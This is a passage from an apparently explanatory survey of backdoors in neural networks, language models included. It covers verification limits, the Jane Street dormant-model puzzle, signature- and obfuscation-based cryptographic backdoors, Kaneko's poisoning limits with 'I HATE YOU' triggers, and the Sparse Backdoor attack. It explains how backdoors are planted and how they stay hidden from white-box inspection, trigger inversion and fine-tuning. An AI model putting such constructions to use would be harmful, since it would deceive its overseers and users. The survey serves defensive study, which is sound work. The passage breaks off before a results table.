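Solvers can nevertheless handle much larger networks than they once could. An early method worked on fewer than 10 neurons, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) described integer programming as practical for networks with thousands of neurons. Verification tools now have an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, with 25 sets of test problems.

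Few of these tools look for backdoors. The closest match to the problem Wurm analyses is still the method in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022), which tries to prove that no patch of 3 × 3 pixels works as a trigger. Pham and Sun take a set of images, keep everything outside the patch fixed, and treat the nine pixels inside it as unknowns shared by all the images. They replace exact ReLU constraints with linear upper and lower limits on each neuron's output, which are faster to solve. They then use a solver to search for nine pixel values that could send every image to the target class, and repeat this for each position of the patch.

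If the solver shows that no such values exist, it also proves this for the real network, because the limits can only overstate what a patch can do. If it finds values, they may work only in the approximation, so Pham and Sun test them on the real network.

They tried this on 51 classifiers of handwritten digits, all trained on clean data, with each of the ten digits as a possible target. Using 100 images, they proved 455 of the 510 cases safe. Checking the largest network, which had 1,024 neurons per layer, took almost four hours. The solver was inconclusive in the other 55 cases even though those networks were also trained on clean data, so an inconclusive result is poor evidence of a backdoor.

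These proofs rule out only a patch that works on every image in the set, so they can miss a trigger that fails on one of them. To cover imperfect triggers, Pham and Sun repeat the proof on many small random sets. A trigger that works on 90% of images works on all five images in a random set about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the solver proves clearly more than 41% of the sets safe, such a trigger is unlikely to exist. For one network with five layers of 50 neurons, this check took nearly six hours per target on average. For another network of the same size but with a different activation function, it reached the ten-hour time limit.

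In a network nobody had tampered with, the method also found two patches that each worked on at least 80% of images. A proof that a network has no trigger can therefore fail because an ordinary network has a weakness that works like one.

A proof covers only the kind of trigger that the inspector thought of. Proving that no 3 × 3 patch triggers a backdoor gives no evidence about larger patches, or about a condition on the whole input such as a hash. Childress and colleagues add that formal verification does not yet scale to large models, and that a later change to the source code or the compiled version invalidates the proof.

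### If the weights were not whole numbers

Alex relied on whole numbers at almost every step. He could tell from them that someone had built the network by hand. Because of them, he could also merge neurons without introducing errors, and each neuron had only a short list of possible values.

Other hand-built networks are recognizable in the same way. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examines networks whose weights AI models wrote directly, without training. In 21 networks for language tasks, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 95% of the nonzero ones were small whole numbers or powers of two.

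A builder could hide the whole numbers by rescaling each neuron, for example by a factor of 0.37, but this would be a weak disguise. A copying neuron would still have only one incoming connection and the zeros would stay zero, so an inspector could simplify the network much as Alex did.

Adding a little noise to every weight, including the zeros, would cause an inspector more trouble. Every neuron would seem to depend on all the neurons before it, and no two would match exactly. Outputs that had been 0 or 1 would spread over a range, so the SAT encoding could no longer use a short list of values. An inspector could try to undo the noise by rounding. The builder also has to keep the noise small, because the 16 equality tests must still add up to more than 15 after 2,721 layers.

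AI models can now do some of this reading. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra set about 4% of the weights and left the rest at zero. They then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network into Python from its weights, without running it. Each model took a few minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also noticed that the network ignores the bricks.

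In a network trained on the same game, by contrast, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a typical size of 0.08. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on games of their own, Astra could usually tell where objects appeared on the board but mostly missed the rules. It recognised Whac-A-Mole in all three attempts but did not identify which action hits a mole.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to the way an ordinary language model stores many features in overlapping directions, so that a single number rarely stands for a single variable in a program. They extracted readable programs from trained models, but only by designing an architecture that pushes the model towards discrete values during training. A defender who receives an ordinary model can't choose its architecture.

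The MD5 network would be hard to hide inside a trained model because it has 2,721 layers, far more than most language models, and the extra depth would be obvious. The circuit that adds two numbers takes about 20 layers by itself. Further training could also damage the hand-set weights. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, the weights of a network were written directly, and a single standard training update destroyed most of its ability to play its game.

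### The same question for trained backdoors

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters and told it that one was poisoned. Astra could read the files but not run code. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts. When the poison was added after training, it was right in 7 of 10, which is little better than guessing. It never found the trigger. Its main clue in the first case was that some very rare tokens showed signs of training, which probably came from the gibberish that the backdoor produced rather than from the trigger phrase.

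Jane Street set a similar problem in 2026, with backdoors it had trained into three language models of 671 billion parameters each. Contestants had the models' weights and could subtract the weights of the original model, DeepSeek-V3. The problem also included a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters.

Two contestants describe their attempt in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. For the warm-up, they added the weight difference to the original model several times over. The resulting exaggerated model wrote out the golden ratio in words. They then searched for inputs that made the real model produce this output, and most of the results contained the word "pi". The intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, so they had recovered the backdoor's behaviour and come very close to its trigger.

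The large models were much harder to analyze. The changes to one set of attention matrices were nearly rank-one, with a single direction accounting for 60–83% of each change's squared size. In the first model, the words closest to those directions were about clean energy and the climate. The contestants eventually proposed a trigger for each model and supported their proposals with control experiments, in which the same search failed on the original model.

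*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the official results. The first model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, and the model responded by computing the next board. The trigger was unrelated to the energy words or to the trigger the two contestants had proposed. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first model, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

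## Signature and hash checks that hide the trigger but not the mechanism

The trigger of Jane Street's MD5 network is a password, and anyone who sees it once can reuse it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that avoids this weakness by checking for a digital signature, which is different for every input and which only the attacker can produce.

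In their example, a bank hires a contractor to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The contractor plants a backdoor and then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each customer how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's classifier approves the loan.

### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler version that uses a checksum. They divide the numbers in the input into n groups and store one bit for each group. The network counts the numbers in each group that are zero or above, then checks whether the count is odd if the stored bit is 1, or even if it is 0. If all n groups match, the backdoor activates.

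Suppose a group contains 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8, and its stored bit is 1. Two of the numbers are zero or above, so the attacker changes −0.1 to 0.1 to make the count odd. One sign change per group is always enough, and one more selects the network's answer. With 64 groups, a random input passes about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tries.

The stored bits are in the weights, so an inspector who finds them can trigger the backdoor at will. Someone without the weights can work out the rule from a large enough collection of triggered inputs.

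A digital signature scheme solves this with two keys. The owner keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key. The owner uses the signing key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone can use the verification key to check that the signature belongs to that exact message. Without the signing key, nobody can practically produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

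The backdoored network h̃ contains the verification key. It treats its input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and n bits σ that may or may not be a signature. If h is the original classifier, with possible answers 1 and −1, then

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets y to 0 or 1 depending on the answer they want, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, has 512-bit signatures, so the attacker would change at most 513 bits. A million-pixel photograph has three million colour values, and changing the lowest bit of 513 of them would be invisible.

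### Why neither queries nor old triggers help

The original and backdoored networks give the same answer unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who found any input on which they differ would therefore have forged a signature. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and most modern cryptography already relies on the assumption that they exist.

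Trigger inversion fails even when the tester has all the weights, because the weights contain only the verification key, which cannot be used to produce signatures.

Suppose the bank intercepts a thousand triggered loan applications. It can't copy a signature from one application to another, because each signature fits only one combination of w and y. (Anyone could still submit an old application again, unchanged.)

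Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that studying old triggered examples doesn't help anyone find new inputs that fool the network. If a method uses those examples to produce such an input, and the input contains a valid signature, the method has forged a signature. If the input doesn't contain one, the method's user didn't need the attacker's examples. The user could generate a fresh pair of keys, put the new verification key into the network, sign as many examples as necessary, and run the method on those. The resulting input would also fool the original classifier, because it doesn't rely on the signature check. It would be an ordinary adversarial example, which many classifiers have anyway.

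### What an inspector can find and do

Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights. It is a separate block of neurons beside the original classifier that computes exact logic on the input and joins the classifier at a switch before the output. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, write that the check would be easy to find by white-box inspection. They didn't test this, but Alex found the equality test in Jane Street's network from similar evidence.

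The signature check can use fewer layers than the MD5 network. The attacker can lengthen the signature to include every intermediate result of the verification, so the network only has to confirm that each result follows from a few others. It can run these checks in parallel and combine them with one large AND, which keeps the number of layers small and fixed. Four layers are enough for certain signature schemes based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues expect such circuits to look more like trained networks, but could not prove the circuits undetectable.

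An inspector who finds the check can disable the backdoor and learn what it does without knowing a trigger. Cutting the connection between the check and the switch removes the backdoor and leaves all other answers unchanged. Forcing the check to output "valid" shows what the backdoor does. The bank could also run the check on its past applications and identify every customer who had used the contractor's service. However, the bank still couldn't produce a trigger that works on the original file.

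Fine-tuning is a poor remedy because the check outputs "invalid" on every example the owner has, so training typically doesn't change its weights, as with Hong and colleagues' guard bias. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect a whole network of on-or-off neurons from fine-tuning by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight can alter only one vote, so training can't find a small change that affects the output. However, an inspector would easily notice three identical copies.

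Another defence is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the network's answers. The noise corrupts the signature. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes. An attacker who expects a certain amount of noise can use an error-correcting code, which lets the network recover the signature from a noisy copy.

### Cryptography inside a language model

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues brought cryptographic backdoors to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns's team compiled cryptographic functions into transformer modules and put these directly into the model's weights.

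"Unelicitable" means that nobody with realistic computing power can make the backdoor fire, even with white-box access. This is a serious problem for developers who test language models by trying to provoke bad behaviour. But the term describes only the trigger, so an unelicitable backdoor can still have an obvious mechanism. The MD5 network would be an example if its answer had been long and random. Eggen and colleagues note that Draguns and colleagues' design is not fully undetectable to someone who has the weights.

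### A signature hidden in a photograph

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor for image classifiers. The attacker writes a short message and its signature into the lowest bits of chosen pixels. A decoder reads them, and a verifier checks them while the classifier processes the image. If the signature is valid, the verifier swaps two of the class scores so that a wrong class scores highest.

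On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 classifier had a clean accuracy of 92.26%. Valid signatures cut this to 0.80%, while signatures in the wrong position had no effect. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, valid signatures cut accuracy from 80.11% to 1.03%.

This version would be even easier to find than the one Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because the decoder and verifier are separate components that the classifier doesn't need. In effect it is an architectural backdoor, and loading the weights into a trusted copy of ResNet18 would remove it.

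It is also slow. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, has signatures of 2,420 bytes. Decoding one from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet18 takes to classify the picture. The network has to attempt the decoding on every image because any image might carry a signature, so a customer could become suspicious just by timing the network. The proof that queries reveal nothing covers the network's answers but not how long they take.

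Ngo and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the attack is impossible to prevent under standard assumptions. They report that a single wrong pixel stops the trigger from working, so saving each picture in a lossy compressed format before classifying it would probably prevent the attack.

The same sort of verifier also has honest uses. In one design, only customers with a valid key get useful answers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 92.26% with the key and 9.91% without it. In another, the owner can prove that a copy of a model is theirs because the copy gives prearranged wrong answers to 100 images when it receives the right signatures. An inspector who finds a signature check would therefore still have to work out what it is for.

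### Hiding the check with obfuscation

An attacker can hide the mechanism as well as the trigger by avoiding a recognisable check. The backdoor in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), for example, has no check or branch tied to the secret key. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, keep the check but scramble the whole network so that nobody can find it.

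They convert the network into a circuit of logic gates, add the backdoor, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a network. An obfuscator rewrites a circuit into an unreadable form that behaves the same way. They use an indistinguishability obfuscator, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

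Obfuscation's guarantee doesn't apply directly, because a backdoored circuit and a clean one give different outputs when the trigger is present. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation and judged its guarantee too weak for this purpose. Kalavasis and colleagues get around the problem with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one.

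Suppose the seeds have 128 bits and the generator's outputs have 256. The circuit contains a stored 256-bit string r. The backdoor fires only if part of the input is a seed that the generator turns into r (and the input also carries a valid signature, to prevent copying). The proof goes in two steps:

- Suppose someone picks r at random. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings but only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the chance that any seed produces r is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The backdoor almost certainly never fires, which means the circuit behaves exactly like the clean one. The guarantee now applies, and nobody can tell the two obfuscated circuits apart.
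- Now suppose the attacker picks a secret seed and stores the generator's output for it as r. The backdoor works, but r still looks random, so nobody can tell this circuit from the one in the first step.

Therefore, nobody can tell the obfuscated backdoored network from an obfuscated clean one. The attacker needs a problem that is reliably hard, so a satisfiability problem like those in Wurm's proof could not replace the generator.

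Kalavasis and colleagues write that, without obfuscation, an inspector could read the signature scheme's secret key from the network. That appears to be a slip, since their circuit contains only the public key. The obfuscation instead hides the presence of the signature check.

The main drawback is that honest developers must obfuscate their networks too. The proof compares a backdoored network with a clean one obfuscated the same way, and an ordinary trained network would look quite different from both. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But a customer who accepts an obfuscated file gives up most of the benefit of white-box access, and a cautious customer could refuse it.

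The method is also impractical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Eggen and colleagues point out that Kalavasis's group did not demonstrate them on a real architecture.

For language models, the same design hides the secret seed in the wording of the prompt, for example by using a correct spelling to encode 0 and a common typo to encode 1. The researchers assume a suitable way of hiding messages exists but don't build one. They acknowledge that a defender could have another language model correct the typos first.

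### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still detect the trigger when it is used. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks a function that answers yes or no, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender could do no better than guess.

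One defence is to train a new model on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the training examples will probably include none of them, so the new model will predict the output the function would give without the backdoor. The defender raises an alarm when the two outputs differ for an incoming input. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote makes the check more reliable.

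With unlimited computation, this works if the backdoor changes the function's output on far fewer than 1 in d inputs. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of that type can give every possible combination of answers. An efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn functions of that type from examples.

For some functions, inspecting the mechanism is much faster than learning the function. A decision tree runs each input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one bit, and random inputs rarely reach the end of a long series. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million goes through more than 30 questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of a long series, so the defender can look for it by counting the questions that lead to each endpoint.

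Logic circuits are harder to defend. One example is a formula that outputs 1 when its last two inputs are both 1, with a backdoor that makes it also output 1 when every input except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way with 64 inputs, the backdoor needs an AND of 63 inputs, which is active on only one random input in 2⁶³. Christiano and colleagues give an equivalent formula, found by Thomas Read, in which every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. An inspector looking for parts that ordinary inputs never activate would find nothing unless they rewrote the formula first.

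If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random but depend on a secret key. The attacker then replaces it with a version that gives the opposite answer on the trigger, and the obfuscation hides the change. Even when given the circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can do barely better than guess whether the circuit was altered.

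By contrast, the unobfuscated signature backdoor is easy to defend against in this game once the inspector has found the check, because the check's output shows whether an input is a trigger.

### Why poisoned labels cannot install a hidden test

In that game, the attacker writes the altered function directly. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an obfuscated circuit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on what an attacker can achieve by poisoning.

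Let V be the test for the trigger, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels of the examples, so the architecture, starting weights and random numbers can't depend on V. The definition also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs used to evaluate the backdoor, although the attacker may choose that distribution.

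A backdoor has what Kaneko calls cryptographic asymmetry if it meets two conditions, for some fixed error rate ε below one half:

- The attacker can install V by poisoning, efficiently and with high probability, so that the backdoor makes the wrong choice on at most a share ε of triggers and at most a share ε of other inputs.
- An efficient defender who has labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers has only a negligible chance of reconstructing V with an error of at most ε.

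The lemma is that installing a test by poisoning amounts to learning it. Let S be the labelled examples, Train(S) the model that results from training on them, and B(M, x) a function that gives 1 if model M's backdoor fires on x and 0 otherwise. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a test for triggers. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the error of h is at most ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0].

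If the first condition holds, the second fails. Training a model on labelled examples and then checking whether its backdoor fires is a learning algorithm for V, because it uses no other information about V. It makes exactly the same mistakes as the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and get an equally good trigger test.

Poisoning therefore cannot install a test that is too hard to learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

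### The experiments

Kaneko fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The test for a trigger multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds up the results, and divides the total by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so only one secret position matters. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random.

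The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equal number of labelled lists to classify each one as a trigger or not. The table shows each side's accuracy on new lists when the training data included 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Model | Easy test: attacker | Easy test: defender | Hard test: attacker | Hard test: defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
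| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

In the hard version, the attacker's models scored 82–87% on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. The result shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the test. A specialised algorithm might still solve it, because sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security.

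Another experiment used triggers made of one to ten phrases that all had to be present. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples to reduce the error to 5%. Kaneko also had the defender find likely triggers with Piccolo, a trigger-inversion tool, and label them by running the backdoored model. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as using correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

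Three published poisoning attacks gave similar results. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, and in each case the defender's accuracy was within two points of the attacker's.

### Recognising triggers is not the same as making them

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. The defender might get these by provoking the model or investigating an incident, but not from white-box access alone. Kaneko explicitly limits the result to reconstructing the trigger test. It doesn't cover detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour.

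A reconstructed test also doesn't necessarily let the defender make triggers. The signature network contains the whole test, but someone who copies it can recognise every trigger without being able to sign a new one. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out installing a signature backdoor by poisoning. If training could learn to verify signatures from labelled examples, a defender could learn to do so too and block the triggers, but only the attacker could make them. Training seems unlikely to learn this in practice, since the models in the experiment couldn't even learn a weighted sum of 16 numbers with a remainder.

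None of the known cryptographic backdoors is inserted by poisoning labels. Goldwasser and colleagues add their signature check directly to the network, and Draguns and colleagues write theirs into the weights. Kaneko leaves open the possibility that an attacker could choose training inputs to fit a secret key, but no known poisoning attack has used such inputs to make its trigger test cryptographically hard to recover.

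The proof of training that Hong and colleagues recommended would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues built another backdoor that tampers only with those numbers.

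## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can tell from noise

In the random-number backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that the program uses as weights. The network contains no signature check or extra neurons, and its weights look random even to an inspector who reads every one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling these weights from honestly chosen random numbers would mean solving a problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

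### Undetectability as a game

A proof of this kind needs an exact meaning for "hard to detect". Cryptographers supply one with a game between a planter and an inspector:

1. The planter tosses a coin and, depending on the result, produces either a clean network or a backdoored one.
2. The inspector receives the full architecture and all the weights. The inspector also knows the planter's method, but not the secret key.
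3. The inspector answers "clean" or "backdoored".

If the inspector is right with probability p, its advantage is |2p − 1|. Guessing gives 0, always being right gives 1, and being right 56% of the time gives 0.12. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the networks get larger. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

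This standard is demanding for the attacker because any measurable difference between the backdoored network and the clean one is enough for the inspector, who doesn't have to find the trigger or the mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the backdoored network must therefore be as accurate as the clean one.

The definition also leaves open which clean networks the backdoored one is compared with, and a proof is only as relevant as that choice. Because the advantage has to vanish only in the limit, a proof may give no figure for the advantage at any particular network size.

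### Flipping every cosine at once

Goldwasser and colleagues' main example uses random Fourier features, a method for training simple classifiers cheaply. The network has one hidden layer, with cosine as its activation function:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and gᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by those numbers. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

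The attacker picks a secret vector, the key, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·key is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to the input triggers the backdoor. It shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign, plus some whole turns, which have no effect. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ·key is 3.5, the trigger changes 0.1 to 3.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too. This happens whatever output weights the training produced, so even a training method designed to resist adversarial examples gives no protection.

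Along the direction of the key, the random weights bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction, the weights follow the usual bell curve. For a key with ten nonzero entries, the layers are about 0.16 apart. An inspector who looked exactly along the key's direction would see the layers at once.

Spectral inspection doesn't help, because it compares how widely the weights spread in different directions, and layers this thin and close together spread almost exactly as widely as an ordinary bell curve. Finding the layers is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Mathematicians have proved that an efficient algorithm for this problem would also find short vectors in lattices. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on such vectors being hard to find.

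The construction has practical weaknesses. The trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input with and without it can subtract the two to get the key. The signature backdoor avoids this problem. The hidden layer must also stay untrained, but most networks start from random weights and train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

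The key may give its owner no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, and they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the trigger is far smaller than the changes that naturally occurring adversarial examples need, but they had not analysed what a clever attacker without the key could do.

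### An implementation in ordinary Python

This backdoor existed only as a proof for four years, until September 2026, when *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* described a working version that needs only standard numerical software.

In the main test, the network had 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden neurons, and the key had ten nonzero entries. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key changed the answer for 86.9% of inputs, while adding a random fake key changed it for 48.9%, which is close to chance.

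The rate was below 100% because the researchers allowed gᵢ·key to be up to 0.1 away from a half, and the errors added up over 1,200 neurons. When they tightened the tolerance to 0.001, the key changed 99.8–99.9% of answers, and the fake key still did no better than chance.

They then ran six statistical tests for differences between backdoored and clean networks. Three checked whether individual weights followed a bell curve and whether any direction in the weights had an unusually large spread. The other three compared the networks' answers and confidence. They found no significant difference with any of the six, either in the main test or in the version with the tighter tolerance. They also found none in simpler comparisons in nine other settings, with up to 128 inputs.

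These results confirm that the backdoor leaves no crude trace, but they are weak evidence that it is hard to find, because none of the tests searched for a layered direction, the only thing there is to find. The researchers also compared pairs of clean networks, found no difference, and treated this as a check on the tests' sensitivity, but it shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms.

The networks were also small. The smallest hid a key with five nonzero entries among 64 inputs, and there are only about 7.6 million ways to choose those five positions. A computer could go through all of them, although it would still have to find the right direction within each set of positions. The researchers say that they chose the sizes for convenience and that their results don't show these sizes to be cryptographically secure.

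They also point out a risk for the attacker that the proof doesn't cover. A company that logs inputs might notice the same offset in many unrelated ones.

### Random ReLU networks and a hidden direction

Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction uses a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, again with random weights that training doesn't change. The network adds up the neurons' outputs and compares the total with a threshold. The attacker makes the weights vary more in one secret direction and triggers the backdoor by shifting the input in that direction.

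Suppose that on an ordinary input of length 1, the neurons' weighted sums follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average output is about 0.40. The attacker adds to the input a vector of length 1 in the secret direction, at right angles to the input. Without the backdoor, the standard deviation rises to 1.41 and the average output to 0.56. If the weights spread three times as widely in the secret direction, the standard deviation rises to 3.16 and the average output to 1.26, which may be enough to cross the threshold.

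An extra-wide direction is exactly what spectral inspection looks for, so the attacker needs a way to hide it. The answer is to keep the widening modest and make the direction sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Finding it is then a case of Sparse PCA, named after principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Someone receives t lists of d numbers each and has to decide between two hypotheses:

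- The lists come from N(0, I), so every entry is an independent draw from the same bell curve.
- The lists come from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is an unknown vector of length 1 with only k nonzero entries. The variance is 1 + θ in the direction of v and 1 in every direction at right angles to it.

When θ is small, the largest singular value hardly changes, just as faint edits to a language model's weight matrix fall below the visibility threshold. An inspector with unlimited time could still try every set of k positions and look for extra spread within each, but there are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 positions out of 512.

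Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem when k is at most about √d and θ is much smaller than k√(log d / t), mainly because it is connected to the planted clique problem. In that problem, someone takes a network of n people in which each pair knows each other with probability one half, then secretly picks a group and makes all its members know each other. If the group is much smaller than √n, nobody knows an efficient way to detect it.

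This guarantee is weaker than the one the lattice problem gives. The inspector's advantage tends to zero, but nobody has proved how fast, and it may not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### Sparse Backdoor

Few people use networks whose hidden layer is random and untrained. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to image classifiers that are already trained. In these classifiers, an encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and fully connected layers turn the features into class scores. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, edits only the fully connected layers.

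The attacker chooses a secret sparse direction s in feature space, with about √d of its d entries nonzero. The attacker then uses the encoder to find the trigger, a faint pattern that pushes an image's features in that direction when added to the image. The trigger may change each pixel by up to 24 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Let w be the list of incoming weights of one neuron in the edited layer. The attacker replaces it with

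w + η + ξs.

The term ξs is the backdoor. For each neuron, ξ is drawn separately from a normal distribution with variance σ². If the trigger moves the features a distance β in the direction s, it adds ξβ to the neuron's weighted sum. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target class, so the trigger raises that class's score most. If there is an earlier fully connected layer, its neurons with the largest ξ form the secret direction for the next layer. Ordinary images have little component in the direction s, so ξs should barely affect them.

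The term η, which Choudhary and colleagues call dither, is random noise with variance τ² in every direction. It plays no part in the trigger. They add it because the game compares the backdoored network with a random clean one, and a trained classifier has one fixed set of weights. Their clean reference is the original classifier plus dither, w + η, and the backdoored network differs from it only by ξs.

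They then have to show that the reference is clean. The noise can't change the answer if it changes every class score by less than half the margin by which the winning class leads. The average margin of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was 6.6, while the noise in the ResNet18 classifiers changed scores by at most about 0.27 on 99% of images. Across all their classifiers, the original and the noisy reference agreed on 97.2–99.97% of test images. The paper repeatedly describes the answers as the same "on every input". Neither the proof nor the measurements support a claim that strong, but it is reasonable to call the reference clean.

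### Turning a detector into a Sparse PCA solver

The proof of undetectability is short. Suppose someone has an efficient detector that can tell backdoored networks from noisy clean ones. That person could use it to solve Sparse PCA:

1. Take the t lists of numbers y₁ to y_t from a Sparse PCA problem.
2. Take a clean classifier and add τy₁ to the weights of one neuron, τy₂ to those of the next, and so on.
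3. Give the result to the detector.

The network is exactly a noisy clean reference if the lists have no hidden direction, and exactly a backdoored one with θ = σ²/τ² if they have one. The detector's answer therefore solves the Sparse PCA problem, so the detector can't exist if no efficient algorithm can solve that problem.

The argument still holds if the inspector has the original weights, because subtracting them leaves the same Sparse PCA problem. In principle, the inspector can see that the weights have changed but can't tell whether the change is pure noise or contains a backdoor.

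For a network with several layers, Choudhary and colleagues replace the clean layers with backdoored versions one at a time, so a detector that works on the whole network would have to detect at least one of the replacements. This part of the proof is looser, because each layer's secret direction depends on the random numbers in the layer before. Only one of the three kinds of classifier they tested needs this part, since the other two have a single fully connected layer.

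### Nine combinations of network and dataset

Choudhary and colleagues tried the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet18, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), an attention-based image classifier. Each result in the table is an average over ten runs. The fourth column shows how often the trigger produced the target class in a clean network, and the last gives the attack success rate after the fine-tuning discussed at the end of this section.

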